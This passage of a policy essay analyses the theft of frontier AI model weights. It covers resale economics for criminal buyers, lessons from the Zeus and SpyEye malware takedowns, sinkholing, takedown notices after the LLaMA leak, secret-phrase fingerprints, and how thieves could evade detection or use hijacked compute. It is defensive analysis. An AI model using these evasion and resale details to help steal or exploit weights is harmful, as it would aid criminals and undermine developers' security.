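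The buyers who could run the model would be well-funded gangs, grey-market resellers and perhaps a few companies. The price a reseller would pay depends heavily on whether other people have a copy. If 2,000 customers would each pay $60 a month and one server could handle them all, a lone reseller would take in $120,000 a month and pay $63,000 for GPUs, leaving $57,000 a month, or $342,000 over six months. If a second reseller bought the weights and took half the customers, each would take in $60,000 a month and lose $3,000.

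So the first buyer has good reason to demand exclusivity, which the gang can't credibly promise, and a second buyer who knows about the first has good reason to stay away. This would slow resale. Nothing similar slowed the spread of Zeus, because a new owner of its code had no large monthly bill to pay.

Stolen computing removes that limit on resale. The two resellers could then share the customers and still take in $60,000 each, less the cost of finding new servers to hijack. Even five would get $24,000 each. Buyers would then keep arriving, and some would start selling their own copies, as happened with Zeus. A ransomware gang that wanted the model only for its own attacks would worry less about rivals having it, so it might buy even a widely shared copy if the price was low enough.

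The stolen file also loses value as open-weight models improve, so the gang would want to sell it quickly and often, much as holders of the Carberp code did when they feared a leak. The price of the Zeus source code fell to zero within about three months of the first known advertisement. The price of stolen weights could also fall to zero if enough buyers had stolen computing power, though fewer people would be able to use the free copies.

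The best customer may be the company the model was stolen from. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training could pay far more than any gang, although it could never be sure that the thieves had deleted their copy. If the company refused and no other buyer appeared, the thieves could carry out a threat like TeamPCP's, partly to persuade their next victim to pay.

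## After a copy is out: arrest, seizure and recall

A leak can't be undone in the sense that nobody can get back every copy of the file. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a report by a US government telecommunications agency, says that the release of model weights, like that of all digital data, "cannot feasibly be reversed". But a victim or a government can still try to stop people from using or improving the file, or to limit the harm it does. Police forces and companies did much of this against Zeus and related malware without ever recovering the source code.

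### Arresting the authors

The case against SpyEye's makers took more than five years. In February 2011, according to the Justice Department, the FBI seized a control server in the US state of Georgia that Hamza Bendelladj allegedly ran. The server controlled just over 200 computers. That summer, FBI sources bought a copy of SpyEye from Aleksandr Panin. A grand jury indicted both men in December, although investigators had not yet fully identified Panin.

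Panin worked from Russia, so the arrests had to wait until the two men travelled. Authorities arrested Bendelladj at Bangkok airport in January 2013 and Panin at Atlanta airport that July. In April 2016 a judge sentenced Panin to nine and a half years in prison and Bendelladj to 15, Krebs on Security reported.

Panin had stopped selling SpyEye long before his arrest, so the arrest didn't end the sales, but it did remove the person best able to improve the program. His customers kept their builders, and thieves were still using SpyEye to get into thousands of bank accounts in the year of both arrests. Police in Britain and Bulgaria arrested four of Panin's clients and associates. Even if all four were customers, they were less than 3% of the 150 or more who had bought the kit.

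Slavik, who wrote Zeus, was still at large when the court sentenced the other two. Arrest works against people who travel or who live where the police will cooperate. An AI company's employee who leaked a model would face a real threat of arrest, but a foreign intelligence officer who stole one would face almost none.

### Seizing the servers

A trojan has to send what it steals to the thief, so every copy must contain some way of finding its control server. An analyst who captures one copy can work out which server it contacts. A court can then order the hosting company to hand over the server, or order the company that manages the web address to redirect it. Defenders usually redirect it to a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the trojan's connections but sends back no criminal commands. Source code cannot be disrupted this way, because it can sit on a private disk for years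 without contacting anyone.

**Citadel.** Microsoft and its partners used this method in their June 2013 action against Citadel. Microsoft's *Initial revelations and results of the Citadel botnet operation* (2013) estimates that the action freed at least two million computers. Nearly 1.3 million internet addresses contacted the sinkhole in one week, but several computers can share an address. When Microsoft also counted the different programs making contact from each address, it got more than 1.9 million. The American court order covered only the half of the servers that were in the United States, and partners abroad had to deal with the rest.

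By 23 July the operation had disrupted about 88% of Citadel botnets, according to Microsoft's *Public-private partnerships essential to fighting cybercriminals*. Owners and internet companies had cleaned only about 40% of the affected computers. The rest still had the trojan, but it was connecting to a server that Microsoft controlled.

AFP's *Global cybercrime ring targeted by Microsoft and FBI* (2013) shows that Microsoft never thought it had eliminated Citadel. Anyone who still had the builder could rent another server, produce trojans that connected to it and start infecting computers again, though replacing a lost botnet took time and money.

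**GameOver Zeus.** Slavik's private version was harder to seize because its infected computers passed instructions to one another. A computer that lost touch with the others used a formula to generate 1,000 web addresses a week, and Slavik needed to register only one to regain contact. But anyone who worked out the formula could generate the same list. The authorities took over the network on 30 May 2014, according to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that helped with the operation. They also seized fallback addresses and pointed them to a sinkhole, a server that receives infected computers' traffic in place of the criminals' own.

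In July the Department of Justice told a court that all or nearly all of the active infected computers were no longer under the criminals' control. CRN's *DOJ* reports that infections had fallen from 200,407 to 137,863 in about a month. The operation also disabled CryptoLocker, ransomware that criminals had been spreading through GameOver Zeus. CryptoLocker could no longer reach the servers it needed to encrypt newly infected computers.

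On 10 July, less than six weeks after the takeover, somebody began sending a modified GameOver Zeus by spam. Krebs on Security (2014) described this as an attempt to resurrect the botnet. The new version dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on a formula that generated 1,000 addresses a day. Researchers at the security company Dell SecureWorks took over one of those addresses and recorded connections from 177 infected computers in twelve hours. TechCentral.ie reported that another company, Arbor Networks, counted 127 victims on 14 July and 8,494 on 25 July, after a large spam campaign.

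That last figure is about 4% of the old botnet's size in June, though the two counts used different methods. The defenders kept control of the original network. So the program was back within weeks, but the criminals had lost nearly all the infected computers they had spent years collecting.

Zloader, a trojan built from the leaked Zeus source code, shows how long leaked code can stay in use. It first appeared in 2015. Security Boulevard (2024) reports that it went quiet at the start of 2018, returned at the end of 2019 and was taken down in April 2022. It came back again in September 2023, and Zscaler's *Technical Analysis of Zloader Updates* (2025) found its developers still changing it two years later, more than 14 years after the Zeus leak. The takedown seems to have kept Zloader away for about 17 months. But it had already disappeared for nearly two years without any known takedown,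 so its developers may have had other reasons to stay away.

### How old copies lost their value

Defenders also made old trojans less useful without acting against the people who had them. Removal tools did this to SpyEye. Banks could have a similar effect by redesigning a login page, because a web inject written for the old layout might no longer work. Browser updates could break a trojan's methods of reading and changing pages.

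A criminal with a good programmer could repair all this. An arrest therefore does more damage when nobody else has the source code, because the product stops improving while defences keep improving. This was roughly the case with SpyEye. Anyone could take over maintaining Zeus, and Citadel's and Zloader's developers did.

Zloader's makers have also changed its use, from robbing bank accounts to getting ransomware gangs into company networks. They may have switched because bank security improved or because ransomware paid more.

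### Cutting off the hardware

A stolen model runs on the thief's machines without needing a control server, so there is no control-server traffic to redirect to a sinkhole. But a frontier model needs a server full of expensive GPUs, and many thieves would have to rent one. A cloud company that knew what the customer was doing could close the account and call the police.

A cloud company usually wouldn't know that a customer was running a stolen model. Stolen models and legitimate open-weight models use hardware in similar ways, and customers expect the company not to inspect their files. A developer could help by telling cloud companies what its files look like, but a thief can encrypt the weights for transfer or alter them enough that a simple comparison would miss them.

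Governments have more influence over who gets the chips. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, announced a rule to stop companies from getting around American chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November.

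This could make it harder for a Chinese company to run a stolen model abroad. It would do little to stop a gang that rents through a front company in Europe or breaks into someone else's cloud account, or a large state that already has the chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control once weights are public, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Rented computing is a plausible chokepoint, at least while the model is too big for cheaper machines.

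### Asking websites to remove copies

After LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, Meta tried to get copies taken down. On 20 March an agent for Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the main code-sharing site, about a repository called llama-dl. Other users had copied the repository, and GitHub applied the single notice to the original and its copies, 403 repositories in all.

Removing LLaMA's weights from a website doesn't stop the torrent, which doesn't depend on any central site. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users had also put the weights on Hugging Face. In June 2023, two senators on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law wrote to Meta that the torrent had made LLaMA available to anyone in the world, "without monitoring or oversight". They asked what takedown notices the company had sent and whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API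 instead of copies, which would have avoided the leak.

Withdrawing a model quickly doesn't help much either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media found that several people had already downloaded the model and reuploaded it elsewhere. Microsoft had published those weights itself, so the case is better evidence of how fast people copy a model than of how well a determined removal campaign might work.

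Anthropic's accidental release of the Claude Code source code led to a much bigger takedown campaign. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) describes a 59.8-megabyte file, which anyone could store for free. A 1.6-terabyte frontier model is nearly 27,000 times as large. Few free sites would host it, and fewer volunteers would keep sharing it by torrent, so removal requests might work better against frontier weights than against source code. The requests would still mostly stop casual users, who couldn't run the model anyway.

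The legal basis for such requests is also uncertain. Meta claimed copyright, but courts have traditionally protected works that people create, and a training process, not a person, sets the numbers in a weights file. In the United States, a government order against sharing weights might also raise a free-speech problem. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

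### Recognising a stolen model

Analytics India Magazine says the person who leaked LLaMA left in the torrent a unique identifier that Meta had added to trace leaks. Several days later the torrent was still up and Meta didn't seem to have acted. Tracing the leaker through the identifier would not remove the copies already in circulation.

A thief can also easily delete an identifier stored as text alongside the weights. A mark in the model's behaviour, such as a trained reaction to a secret phrase, is harder to find. Suppose a developer uses ten such phrases, and an unrelated model has a one in a hundred chance of giving the expected reply to each. If the thief's further training removes half the marks, five still work. The chance that an unrelated model would match at least five of the ten is about one in 40 million, assuming the matches are independent, so the developer could be very confident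 that the model was its own.

A company might first learn of a theft by testing a suspicious new service for its mark. If each copy carried a different mark, the test could also show which supplier had lost one. The result could persuade a cloud company to close an account, or support a lawsuit against a business selling the model's answers.

General resemblance is much weaker evidence. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up its style and sometimes its name, so similar behaviour may come from distillation rather than theft of the weights. No test can identify a model that the developer can't query. If an intelligence agency used stolen weights only on its own computers, the developer couldn't test them with the secret phrases.

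### Repairing the targets

When a developer finds a way around its model's safeguards, it can fix the version on its own servers but not a stolen copy. The thief may well have removed the safeguards already.

The developer's one advantage is that it also has the model, so it can look for flaws in important software and get them fixed, perhaps before the thief finds them. NTIA similarly says of published models that the abilities that help an attacker find flaws can also help a defender. It lists other benefits of open weights, such as letting organisations analyse sensitive data without sending it to an AI company. But law-abiding defenders mostly couldn't use a stolen model, so they would get few of these benefits, while criminals could make full use of it.

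Patching also works against only some dangers. A software company can fix a flaw in a browser, but it can't stop people from believing a convincing fraudulent phone call. Patches don't protect organisations that fail to install them, as the EternalBlue attacks showed.

### What the law required in late 2026

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a US export control specifically for model weights. The control's classification number is 4E091 (Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). The rule divided countries into three tiers, with different licensing requirements for chips and certain weights (Miller & Chevalier).

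The control covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's rough estimates put Grok 4 above that threshold and GPT-5 below it. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that the control also exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight ones. A closed model could therefore fall outside the control as open-weight models caught up.

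The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* included guidance that cloud companies helping certain foreign companies train a covered model should ask whether the customer meant to export it. That might have caught a careless customer. A thief would be unlikely to apply for an export licence, but the licence requirement could have given prosecutors another charge.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS had not specifically addressed the weights control. A press release doesn't normally repeal a regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO, Congress's auditor, whether this press release itself legally counted as a rule, and the GAO issued a decision in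 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies have to judge the risk themselves. BIS presents its November 2026 rule as a measure about chips and servers. American law therefore offers no dependable export control on frontier weights, although a company would be rash to assume that it could send them anywhere.

Reporting duties are also patchy. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. But a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company could have its best model stolen and owe the state no report under that provision.

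The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by the harm they cause. A stricter code of practice, published in July 2025 to accompany the Act, commits companies that sign it to make a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, expressly including the theft of weights. Signing is voluntary, and a company that never notices a theft cannot report it.

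Reporting a theft early would be valuable because most of the possible responses are time-sensitive. Cloud companies could look for suspicious customers, and software makers could start fixing their products before the thief had the model running. It would be too late for much of this if the theft were reported only after someone had died.

### Prevention or preparation

Wasil and colleagues argue that governments should put most of their effort into preventing theft, because weights cannot be "unreleased". Once several actors have a copy, a response may require all of them to agree. They suggest that a government could order a security lockdown of the data centre, put diplomatic pressure on the suspected attacker, or pre-emptively disrupt the attacker's hacking operations. For the most dangerous models, they consider moving the research into a secure national laboratory.

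Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, takes nearly the opposite view and expects model weights to follow the same course as the source code of Unix, an operating system from the telecommunications company AT&T. In the 1970s and 1980s AT&T gave universities the code under strict legal terms, which people largely ignored. They passed copies around for years, until the free system Linux made the code hardly worth keeping secret. Muffett notes that within two years of the LLaMA leak people were running a 671-billion-parameter model on $1,500 PCs.

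The Unix story is a good reason to doubt that secrecy can protect a company's lead for long. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that secrecy can protect the public, since a student with an illicit copy of Unix was no danger to a hospital. The events also took about twenty years to unfold. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, keeping it from criminals for even six months could prevent a lot of damage. At 4 bits per parameter, a 671-billion-parameter model takes up about 335 gigabytes, so a $1,500 PC would run it very slowly.

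The value of those months depends on whether defenders use them to repair flaws. Suppose that defenders with early access to a new model need six months to repair the most important flaws it can find, and that an equally good open-weight model will appear after eight. If nobody steals the closed model, the repairs are finished two months before criminals can download anything like it. If a gang steals it after one month, the gang has five months to attack before the repairs are finished. If the repairs took only three months, the gang would have two. If nobody repairs anything, preventing the theft only delays the attacks until the eighth month.

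Preparation is necessary whether or not anyone steals a model, because open-weight models will probably reach the same level within about a year. Preparation also helps against thefts that nobody detects. Prevention is most valuable for a model well ahead of anything public, and for abilities that have no quick defence, such as help with biological weapons. Companies can pay for much of prevention themselves, while preparation depends on thousands of organisations that have never trained a model and may be slow to install an update.
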